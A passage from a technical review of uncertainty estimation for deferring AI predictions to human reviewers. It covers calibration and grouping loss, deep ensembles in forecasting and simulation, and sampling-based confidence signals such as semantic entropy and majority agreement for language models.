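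The result also depends on the error measure. As the less confident forecasts drop out, the failure rate of the accepted conjectures falls, but their Brier score worsens, from 0.35 for all 87 to 0.42 for the top 45 and 0.47 for the top nine. The Brier score rises because it also depends on the size of the forecasts, and a failure adds more to it at a forecast of 0.85 than at 0.55. To test ranking for deferral, the tester should plot the error rate, or the harm from the errors, among accepted cases.

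### The same forecasts under two deferral rules

If a failed attempt costs the institute four times as much as giving the problem to a mathematician, the cost threshold is 0.75. Seventeen conjectures had forecasts that high. The forecasts implied that the AI would solve 13.5 of them, but it solved four. The 13 failures would cost as much as 52 referrals, about three times the cost of referring all 17 problems.

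An institute that can run AI attempts on only 17 problems must choose which 17. The 17 with the highest forecasts had a success rate of 23.5%, against 7.1% for the other 70, a 3.3-fold difference. They included four solved problems, whereas a random choice of 17 would be expected to include 1.8, so the gain over random choice is 2.3-fold. Khaitan and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish a saving in computing time, since they did not hold the effort per problem constant.

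Recalibration, which maps each forecast to an observed success rate, would lead the institute to refer every conjecture, because the highest success rate in any bin is 37.5% and the cost rule requires 0.75. Referring them all is the right decision at those costs. Leaving any of these problems to the AI would be worthwhile only if a failed attempt cost less than 1.6 times as much as a referral.

A small correction to a model's confidence scores can sharply change how many answers clear a threshold. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, recalibrated the confidence of a Qwen model on hard mathematics problems and applied a threshold of 0.90. The correction lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so coverage, the share of answers accepted, fell from 73% to zero. Operators should therefore check how many cases lie just above and below the threshold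 before relying on any coverage figure.

### Grouping loss

A signal can be calibrated at every value it takes and still be wrong for every subgroup. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. A reader could predict these errors from the questions. The confidence is too low for most questions and much too high for those about time.

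Grouping loss measures how much the true chance of being right varies among cases with the same confidence. In squared terms it is

grouping loss = average of (true probability − calibrated probability)²,

where the calibrated probability is the success rate among all cases with that confidence. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Dey and colleagues show that the expected Brier score is the sum of noise in the outcome, grouping loss and miscalibration. Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration. If the model had stated 0.9 for every answer, correcting this to 0.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, and all of the remaining 0.16 would be grouping loss.

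The consequences for deferral depend on where the subgroups lie relative to the threshold. Suppose a system states 0.80 for all loan applications and is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A threshold of 0.75 accepts every application. If a human review counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, the average loss is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 per application. Accepting the salaried applicants and deferring the others would reduce it to 0.6, but no threshold on the stated confidence can separate the two groups, because both have the same value.

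The conjecture study offers weak evidence of the same problem. In the set of 92, the mean forecast was about 65% for the 46 lesser-known problems and 58% for the 46 better-known ones, but the model solved eight of the lesser-known problems and one of the better-known. The difference may be due to chance, because there were so few successes and several were linked. If it is real, a correction based only on the forecast would still be too pessimistic for the lesser-known problems and too optimistic for the others.

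*Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but have high grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models. It criticizes earlier calibration methods for measuring only average performance, which can hide biases in confidence toward people of particular nationalities.

Testers can't observe the true probability of a single answer, so they have to estimate grouping loss from groups of similar cases. After recalibrating the signal, they can divide the cases by features such as topic or applicant type, calculate the average difference between outcome and confidence in each group, and average the squared differences. For the loan system the differences are +0.15 and −0.15, which gives 0.0225. This is a lower bound, because each group may contain further differences. However, random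 variation raises the estimate. With 20 cases in each group and 80% accuracy, it adds about 0.008, which testers should subtract.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) developed estimators that converge on the full grouping loss as the number of cases grows. The paper also estimates the excess decision risk, the extra expected cost of deciding from the signal rather than making the best decision possible from the same inputs. In the loan example, this excess risk is zero for salaried applicants and 0.4 reviews per self-employed applicant, because acting costs 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 reviews and deferring costs 1.

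Melo and colleagues tested language models on questions with noisy outcomes. They found substantial grouping loss, which was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. The estimators also identified subgroups in which the models were systematically overconfident or underconfident. When they passed cases with high excess decision risk to a stronger model, they obtained higher accuracy at lower cost than with competing methods. This test used the stronger model in place of a human reviewer, so the size of the gain may differ with people, whose errors and costs are different.

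Dey and colleagues measured how much information a single confidence score leaves out. For each of four small open models, they trained two predictors of whether the model's answers were correct. The full predictor used the model's internal states and answer probabilities. The other used only the original confidence score and had to keep the answers in the same order. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the full predictors had Brier scores 0.012 to 0.017 lower for all four models. On a set of science questions, the advantage was clear for only one model. Better predictions did not always lead to better deferral. For a Llama model on the science questions, decisions based on the full predictor had a higher cost than those based on simpler scores at every review cost tested.

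Their audit for errors that remain after recalibration tests whether the differences between outcome and confidence are related to features of the cases. It first averages over all answers to the same prompt, because those answers tend to share mistakes. In a simulation where two subgroups had opposite errors at each confidence level, the audit detected the errors, but a test that used only the confidence did not. The audit can find only errors related to the features it includes. If an operator omits employment type from the loan data, the audit could find no errors even if the system is overconfident about every self-employed applicant.

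## Ensembles of separately trained models

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat. The ensemble's answer is the average of those predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017 as a simple way to measure uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because in several independent comparisons they beat approximate Bayesian methods, which estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights. It adds that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

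For numerical predictions, each member of the original method outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a member for giving the true value a low probability, so a variance that is too small or too large raises the loss. The ensemble's total variance is then

total variance = average of σ_m² + variance of the μ_m.

The average of σ_m² estimates the noise in the outcome, and the variance of the means measures the members' disagreement.

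Many ensembles leave out the noise term because their members are point predictors, which output a single number and usually learn by minimizing squared error. Suppose the members' means have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Members that predict distributions would give a total standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, while point predictors would give only 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns against treating the spread among point predictors as the total uncertainty.

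### Errors that all members share

Gallant and Wilson write the error of each member as b + δ_m, where b is the error common to all members and δ_m comes from that member's random seed. When one member's prediction is subtracted from another's, b cancels out. The spread therefore estimates only σ_δ, the standard deviation of the seed-driven part. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

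b² + σ_δ²/M + variance of the noise,

where M is the number of members. If b is 3, σ_δ is 1 and there is no noise, ten members have a typical error of 3.02 and a spread-error ratio of 0.35. With a hundred members the error is still 3.00 and the ratio 0.33. Subtracting the average error over all cases helps only if b is the same everywhere, and it usually varies from case to case.

Ensemble members make shared errors because they have the same design, input data and training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to random training from the uncertainty due to having drawn one particular training set, and a deep ensemble captures only the first. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) found the practical consequence in networks that imitate physical equations, where ensembles trained on different datasets of the same kind gave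 noticeably different estimates of how large the errors would be.

When ensemble members predict distributions, their noise estimates can include some of the error they share. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this on artificial data with almost no noise, where a restriction on the networks kept them from fitting the true curve in one region. The members predicted high noise there and hardly disagreed. A deferral rule based on total variance could have caught those cases, but one based on disagreement would have missed them. The noise estimates can include a shared error only where the training data reveal it.

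Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, gives an example of ensemble members that are all wrong at once. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thickness of its two parts. The networks were tested on five other crashes. Chavare compared this ensemble with a single network using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each of 50 runs and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. The bands below, for one point on the beam, extend two standard deviations either side of the mean and should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

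| | Ten-member ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.89% | 4.50% |
| Share of time steps with the truth inside the band | 42% | 100% |
| Average width of the band | 7.7 mm | 13.8 mm |

In two of the five tests, the ensemble's band contained the truth only 5% and 6% of the time. Nine of the networks agreed almost perfectly and shared the same bias. In the other three tests, coverage reached 65% to 67%, but only because the tenth network had trained badly and its predictions widened the band. Its average error was 6.69%, compared with about 2.5% for each of the others. Another set of random seeds might not have produced such a network, in which case the band would have been even narrower.

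Chavare concludes that dropout gave the more trustworthy uncertainty estimates, but five crashes are too few to establish this. The dropout band was also nearly as wide for the best-predicted crash (14.3 mm) as for the worst (15.3 mm), so it would have helped little in choosing which designs to simulate in full.

### Disagreement in unfamiliar cases

Developers often hope that an ensemble's members will disagree more on inputs unlike the training data, because their predictions there depend more on chance. Gallant and Wilson's river-flow study tested this with ten networks trained on daily weather and flow records from 1980 to 2005. The test covered 877,729 daily flows at the 269 catchments from 2013 to 2022. Each network predicted a single value for each flow, with no uncertainty estimate of its own.

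The study reports an under-dispersion factor, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the spread, corrected for ensemble size. Its inverse is the spread-error ratio with the average error removed.

| Test days | Under-dispersion factor | Spread-error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| All but the highest tenth of observed flows | 2.1 | 0.48 |
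| Highest tenth of observed flows | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| Observed flows above the 1980–2005 record | 17.9 | 0.06 |

The spread grew with the flow, but the error grew faster. Across the lower nine tenths of predicted flows, the error was about 2.5 times as large when the spread doubled. No single factor can correct the spread, because one that is right for ordinary days is too small for floods.

The figure of 17.9 needs some caution because it comes from only 603 daily flows, chosen because the river turned out to be extremely high. Choosing days this way favours those on which the networks predicted too little. This effect probably also explains part of the difference between 5.8 for the highest observed flows and 4.3 for the highest predicted ones. Flow measurements are also least certain during extreme floods, though Gallant and Wilson cite typical errors of 10% to 20%, which are too small to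 explain the increase. An operator sees only the prediction, so should use the rows for predicted flows.

The ranking was much better. The table shows the error remaining after removing the most uncertain days, as a percentage of the original error.

| Removed | By spread | By predicted flow | Ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all days | 29% | 35% | 14% |
| 50% of all days | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
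| 10% of the days with the highest observed flows | 61% | 67% | 21% |

Gallant and Wilson describe the ranking as near-ideal because the area between the curve for spread and the ideal curve is only 0.071, where 0 is perfect. But much of this success comes from errors being larger when there is more water, which a single network's predicted flow already captures. Among the highest-flow days, when a flood forecaster would most need help, removing the tenth with the largest spread left 61% of the error, about three times what the ideal ranking would have left.

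Good ranking in a catchment also did not mean that the spread was the right size there. Errors exceeded the corrected spread in all 269 catchments, and under-dispersion tended to be slightly worse where ranking was best.

Separately trained copies of some network designs make nearly the same predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in graph neural networks, which repeatedly mix information between connected data points, such as neighbouring traffic sensors along a road. The predictions stayed close even when the inputs shifted and errors grew. The ensemble then improved the log-likelihood score by less than 3%, and on one dataset a different type of model did better by producing much higher uncertainty estimates.

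### Members that share layers and inputs

Training several complete networks takes a lot of compute, so some developers let the members share most of their layers. Singh tested such an ensemble in the robotics model whose training data is unrecorded. This model is a learned simulator that predicts how a four-legged robot moves, and developers use it to train the robot's controller. When the ensemble's five members disagree, the controller receives a lower reward, which should steer it away from situations that the simulator predicts badly.

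Over 100 simulated steps, or two seconds of movement, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution. Errors grow as a simulation goes on, so the step count also ranks them to some extent. Disagreement ranked them better than the step count did from the eighth step onward.

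Singh found two causes in the design. First, the members shared a trunk that held 89% of each member's parameters, so they could differ only in how they processed its output. Second, at every step the software averaged the five members' predictions and gave all of them the average as their next input, so small differences between members never built up, although errors did. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

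To measure the effect of the trunk, Singh trained new ensembles with and without one.

| Ensemble of five | Approximate spread-error ratio after one step | Coverage over 100 steps, each member continuing from its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 0.08 | 33% |
| Singh's models with a shared trunk | 0.36 | 46% |
| Singh's separately trained models | 0.62 | 60% |

Separate training helped, but even separately trained models had too little spread after a single step, before errors could accumulate. The table's results for Singh's own models come from only four stretches of movement. In a comparison over 20 stretches, with three separately trained models instead of five, coverage rose less, from 42% to 48%.

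The published model's members also predicted variances, but the software trained them with the wrong loss. It drew a random value from each predicted distribution and minimized the squared distance between that value and the truth. The expected value of this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the truth, so the loss is always lowest when σ is zero. After training, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the error. In an artificial test with known noise, the same type of network recovered the right noise level once Singh used the likelihood instead. The mistake did not affect the reward, which ignored these variances, but an operator who relied on them would have had almost no protection.

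### Weather ensembles with nearly the right spread

Several AI weather models have spread-error ratios close to 1. Their ensemble members usually come from one network with random noise added, and the training loss scores the members together. In a standard deep ensemble, the loss scores each network separately, so nothing in training ties the networks' disagreement to their errors.

With two members, the fair CRPS is their average distance to the truth minus half the distance between them. Suppose that the temperature will be 10 or 14 degrees with equal probability and nothing in the input shows which. Squared error is lowest if both members predict 12, which gives a fair CRPS of 2. If each member instead picks 10 or 14 at random, the average score is lower, at 1. Training on this score therefore rewards members for spreading out as widely as the outcomes do.

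*FourCastNet 3* was trained with 16 ensemble members and a loss based on the CRPS. In tests with 50 members over 2020, its spread-error ratios approached 1. The rank histograms showed slightly too much spread in the first 24 hours, then too little, and finally became flat.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* starts with a single network that gave no uncertainty estimates. It adds random noise to the part that estimates the current weather and dropout to the part that forecasts, then trains the model further with the fair CRPS. The average ratio of spread to error was 1.03 one day ahead, 0.95 after five days and 0.93 after ten, without any later correction. The forecasts were still much less skilful than those of ECMWF's ensemble. Their CRPS was 71% worse after one day, although ECMWF's spread was too large at that point, with a ratio of 1.24. A deferral rule may work better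 with a less accurate model whose spread is reliable, but human reviewers would have more cases to handle.

Even this kind of training has produced too little spread for storms. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a US regional model. The main version, which uses diffusion to refine random noise into a forecast over repeated steps, had too little spread for many variables. The version trained on the CRPS came close to a ratio of 1 for most variables, but still had too little spread for rainfall and for radar reflectivity, which indicates a storm's intensity. Most training examples contain little or no rain, so heavy storms have little effect on the average score.

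An ensemble can also have ample spread overall but be overconfident about rare events. In the same study, a conventional US ensemble had more spread than error for three-hour rainfall at every forecast time. But when it gave its highest probabilities for rainfall of 25.4 mm or more, that much fell only about 16% of the time. The diffusion model's highest probabilities were also too high, but that much rain fell about 39% of the time.

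Random sampling does not guarantee the right spread. In *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, Sallam, Coe and colleagues (2026) drew 20 flood forecasts from one diffusion model and found spread-to-error ratios between 0.35 and 0.73. The forecasts and the detailed simulation that served as the truth all used the same observed rainfall, so rainfall errors cannot explain the shortfall in spread. In real use, the model would run on forecast rainfall, whose errors would add to the forecast error but not to the spread.

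### What disagreement measures

Developers often treat disagreement among the models as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The usual justification is Bayesian. Many sets of weights are compatible with the training data, and each trained network is one of them, so their disagreement should show what the data don't determine. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states that the ensemble is a decent approximation if it has enough members and they vary enough.

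Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement instead follows from the training procedure. The argument uses a problem with two regions. All the training cases lie in region 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In region 1 the outcome is always the same, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and region 0 contains no information about which. The uncertainty about region 1 is one bit, all of it due to missing knowledge. A single case from region 1 would remove this uncertainty, but even a million more cases from region 0 would not reduce it.

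Young's first result, the collapse theorem, concerns networks that have learned from many versions of such a problem. It assumes that

- the networks are able to represent the best possible prediction, and no other prediction has an expected loss as low;
- with enough training, every network approaches that prediction, whatever its random seed;
- the measure of disagreement is bounded, changes smoothly and is zero when all members agree.

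The best prediction for region 1 is 50%. Every member's prediction approaches that value, so their disagreement falls to zero even though they still lack one bit of information. Young confirmed this with eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

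This failure matters only for some deferral rules. A rule based on disagreement alone would accept the case, but a rule that defers when the averaged probability is below 0.75 would send it to a person, because the members still predict 50%, which is correct given the information available to them.

The other result, the inflation theorem, applies when many different predictors fit the training data perfectly. Young analyses linear models with more weights than training cases. Training adjusts only the combinations of weights that the data determine and leaves the others at their random starting values. For a new case x, the variance between members is

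α² × ‖Px‖²,

where α is the typical size of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training data never covered. If the true weights vary with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² × ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting that developers choose for other reasons. Starting weights twice as large would double the spread without any change in what the data reveal. Simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

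Young presents this as evidence against using disagreement to measure uncertainty, but the formula still supports using it to rank cases. The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every case, so the spread puts cases in the right order and only its size is arbitrary. This resembles the results for the rivers and the robot, although real networks are not linear and the correct formula assumes that the true weights vary equally in all directions.

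Another reply to Young is that real ensembles meet neither set of assumptions exactly, because developers stop training early and tune the starting weights. Young accepts this and places real ensembles between the two cases, so the theorems cannot predict how far off a particular ensemble will be. A further reply draws on Osband and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that members can be true samples of the possibilities the data leave open if their starting weights come from a suitable prior distribution and training ties each member to its starting point. Young answers that ordinary training meets neither condition.

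Another objection is that when people call uncertainty epistemic, few mean that more of the same data will always remove it; they mean that some data would. Young replies that many systems still respond to high uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. Deferral avoids this mistake if the reviewer can obtain a different kind of information, as in the flu-or-allergy case.

Results for language models are more favourable to using disagreement as an uncertainty estimate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss due to missing knowledge into a visible part, which appears as disagreement between separately trained models, and an invisible part, which includes their shared errors. Disagreement fell by 17% to 37% with a tenfold increase in parameters, but the invisible part shrank faster, so the visible share grows with model size. This share is an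 average and does not show whether the models disagree on the particular answers that are wrong.

### Choosing and checking an ensemble

An operator should first find out how an ensemble's members differ, because the label "deep ensemble" is often wrong. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that used neural networks to outline organs or tumours in medical images. Seven of the ten studies labelled as using a deep ensemble had instead reused the models from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data.

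Kirscher and colleagues compared an ensemble of five cross-validation models with a deep ensemble of five networks trained on all the data, using three sets of images. Accuracy was about the same. The deep ensembles had lower calibration errors on all three sets, for example 16.7% instead of 19.3% on one. They also ranked failures slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. On images from other hospitals or with unusual conditions, neither type was consistently better. The deep ensemble is the better choice for deferral, though the gain is modest and may not justify retraining five large networks.

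An operator with a fixed review budget should compare the ensemble's spread with signals that require no extra models, such as the size of the prediction or the number of steps ahead being predicted. If one of these ranks errors as well as the spread does, a single network is enough. The operator should also compare the signals on difficult cases alone, since a signal can rank errors well overall just by separating easy cases from hard ones.

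If the deferral rule depends on the size of the error, the members should predict distributions, or the developers should train them together on a score such as the fair CRPS. The operator should check which loss function the software uses, then measure the spread-error ratio within groups of similar predictions. Rescaling the spread can correct a shortfall in spread that stays the same within each group. For yes/no outputs, the operator should test the calibration of the averaged probability and base deferral on that probability, not on disagreement alone.

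Recalculating the spread with each member left out in turn shows whether one badly trained network accounts for most of it. The spread is also imprecise when an ensemble has few members. If predictions are normally distributed, the spread in a single case is uncertain by about a third with five members and about a quarter with ten, so some cases will fall on the wrong side of a threshold by chance.

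*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that measuring disagreement among the models does not directly compare a new case with the training data. Deferring new kinds of cases therefore requires a separate check for inputs or predictions outside the range of the training records.

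## Sampled answers and token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token-probability score combines the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n),

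where p_i is the probability of the i-th token given all the text before it, and n is the number of tokens. The root makes long and short answers comparable, since the plain product shrinks with every token. The score is nearly free, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

However, token probabilities measure confidence in a wording rather than in an answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 35% of the time and "The capital is Canberra" 25% of the time. The answer is always the same, but no single reply has a probability above 40%.

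A token's probability also depends on the text before it. Once a model has written an argument for option D, "D" is almost certain to come next, even if another attempt would have produced an argument for B. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that chose D with near-total token confidence but gave D, A, B, D and C in five samples. If the samples had come from the same probabilities, nearly all of them would have been D, so the sampling must have used a different prompt or settings, to which the near-total confidence did not carry over.

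### Majority share and semantic entropy

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary. The operator sends the model the same question k times, extracts the final answer from each reply, and groups answers with the same meaning. Exact matching is enough for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For free text, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) groups two answers if a second model judges that each follows from the other.

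The majority share, often called self-consistency, is the share of samples in the largest group. Semantic entropy also reflects how the remaining samples are divided:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c),

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. If ten samples form groups of 7, 2 and 1, the majority share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same majority share but an entropy of 0.94. The entropy is zero if all ten samples agree and 2.30 if they all differ.

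Both signals are coarse when few answers are sampled. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, because there are seven possible combinations of group sizes. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, so drawing another ten could easily move the case across a threshold.

Mistakes in grouping also add noise. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples named Canberra but added different invented details. None of these replies implied another, so they were grouped separately, and the entropy was close to its maximum even though the samples agreed on the answer. Extracting the short answer before grouping solved the problem.

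Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the grouping of sampled answers by meaning in 2023. In *Nature* in 2024, Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy as a way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Their version weighted the groups by the model's probabilities, whereas many later tests count samples. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later benchmark in which meaning-based scores outperformed token-based ones.

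### Why samples are not a weather ensemble

Sampling can reveal an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, the majority share is 1 and the entropy is zero. Both measures then indicate certainty, just as they would if the answer were right.

Sampled answers also lack the deliberate disturbances of a weather ensemble. Their spread depends on the temperature, a setting that the operator can change without changing the model's knowledge. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, these become 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. At a temperature of zero, every sample is the same.

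For questions with two possible one-token answers, changing the temperature changes the confidence in each answer but not how the questions rank by confidence. Temperature therefore matters for a cost threshold but hardly matters for a budget rule.

All samples also come from the same weights, so they share any error that the weights produce every time. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a model that wrote three differently worded programs that all behaved in the same wrong way, so the entropy was zero. Drawing more samples measures the variation within one model more precisely, but doesn't show how other models trained on similar data would answer.

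### The effect of post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations (instruction tuning) and human preferences between answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study also found that instruction tuning and written-out reasoning each break this calibration.

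Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. A threshold of 0.95 on the token-probability score would have accepted 6% to 13% of the base models' answers, and 3% to 4% of those were wrong. The same threshold would have accepted 24% to 40% of the tuned models' answers, and 11% to 26% of those were wrong. Part of this increase came from the chat format, but without it the tuned versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions.

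Sampling did not solve the problem. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than guessing, for tuned models. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each of the tuned models' confident errors, and in 68.4% of cases all ten gave the same false answer.

Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect in the Qwen3 family, where post-training improved both the ECE and the AUROC of token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The tasks could explain the difference, since Tao and colleagues asked for reasoning and a fixed answer format, which base models often handle badly, while Huang and colleagues asked for short facts. An operator should therefore test the tuned model on the intended task rather than rely on a general rule about post-training.

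### Ranking and calibration in recent tests

Sampling several answers to a question helps separate wrong answers from right ones well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering. The table gives their results with eight samples per question, along with results from Pishehvar and colleagues with ten samples and Arana and colleagues with five.

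| Model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | School mathematics | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mathematics, multiple choice and format instructions | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | Same | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Same | 0.64 |
| Three reasoning models | Mathematics | 0.79 |
| Same three | Sciences | 0.76 |
| Same three | Humanities, law and business | 0.71 |

GPT-4o made few errors, so its figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.77. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. The contrast with mathematics likely arises because calculation errors vary between attempts, whereas a misconception learned from the training data does not.

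A high AUROC can also reflect only how hard the questions are. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that counted the digits and operations in each question scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model. But on the school mathematics problems, semantic entropy scored 0.871, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution and 0.647 for token probabilities.

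The majority share is often much too high to use as the probability that the answer is correct. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column is the error rate when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

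| Model | Mean majority share | Accuracy of majority answer | ECE | Error rate at 80% agreement or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. A rule that accepted its answers at 80% agreement would have accepted 77% of them, and almost half of those would have been wrong. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test (48 questions) of newer Claude models. Opus 4.7's answers were more consistent than Sonnet 4.6's, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36% against 20%).

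Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so for 56%. Shuffling the options between samples would make a preference for a position show up as disagreement among the answers.

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 685,000 long-form answers that 12 tuned and reasoning models gave to science and mathematics questions. They drew ten samples per prompt and compared four signals, including the confidence that models state in words. The best calibrated signal was how often an answer appeared among the samples. It matched accuracy well even on GPQA, where Ding found large errors.

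The design of the test may explain much of this difference. Müller and colleagues had the models reason about each option separately and judge it correct or incorrect. With one correct option in four, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, so consistent answers were more likely to be right than in Ding's test. The written reasoning probably helped too, since it gave the best calibration in Ding's results.

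Longer reasoning can make sampling less informative. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning at equal token budgets. With long reasoning, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was a much worse guide to which answers were wrong. The model may generate and reject alternatives within one long attempt that would otherwise appear in separate samples. Müller and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning on token probabilities varied by developer. The gpt-oss and Magistral reasoning models put nearly all the probability on one option, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread it more and were better calibrated.

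### How often errors repeat

Several studies have counted errors that recur across repeated samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. In Ding's study, participants wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. Rewording the prompt would therefore not have exposed these errors. A few of the answer keys may have been wrong, which would make the true figure somewhat lower.

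These rates come from hard questions and mostly from older or smaller models. For another system, the relevant figure is the error rate among unanimous answers in its own test set. If 5% of those answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold on agreement leaves a 5% error rate among accepted cases.

### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model can reveal errors that the first repeats every time. The benefit depends on how often the two are wrong together. For yes/no questions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula

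chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the system defers whenever they disagree.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Deferred | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
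| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The second model removes most of the risk if its errors are independent of the first model's, but little if the correlation is 0.8. In that case, the low deferral rate makes the system look better than it is.

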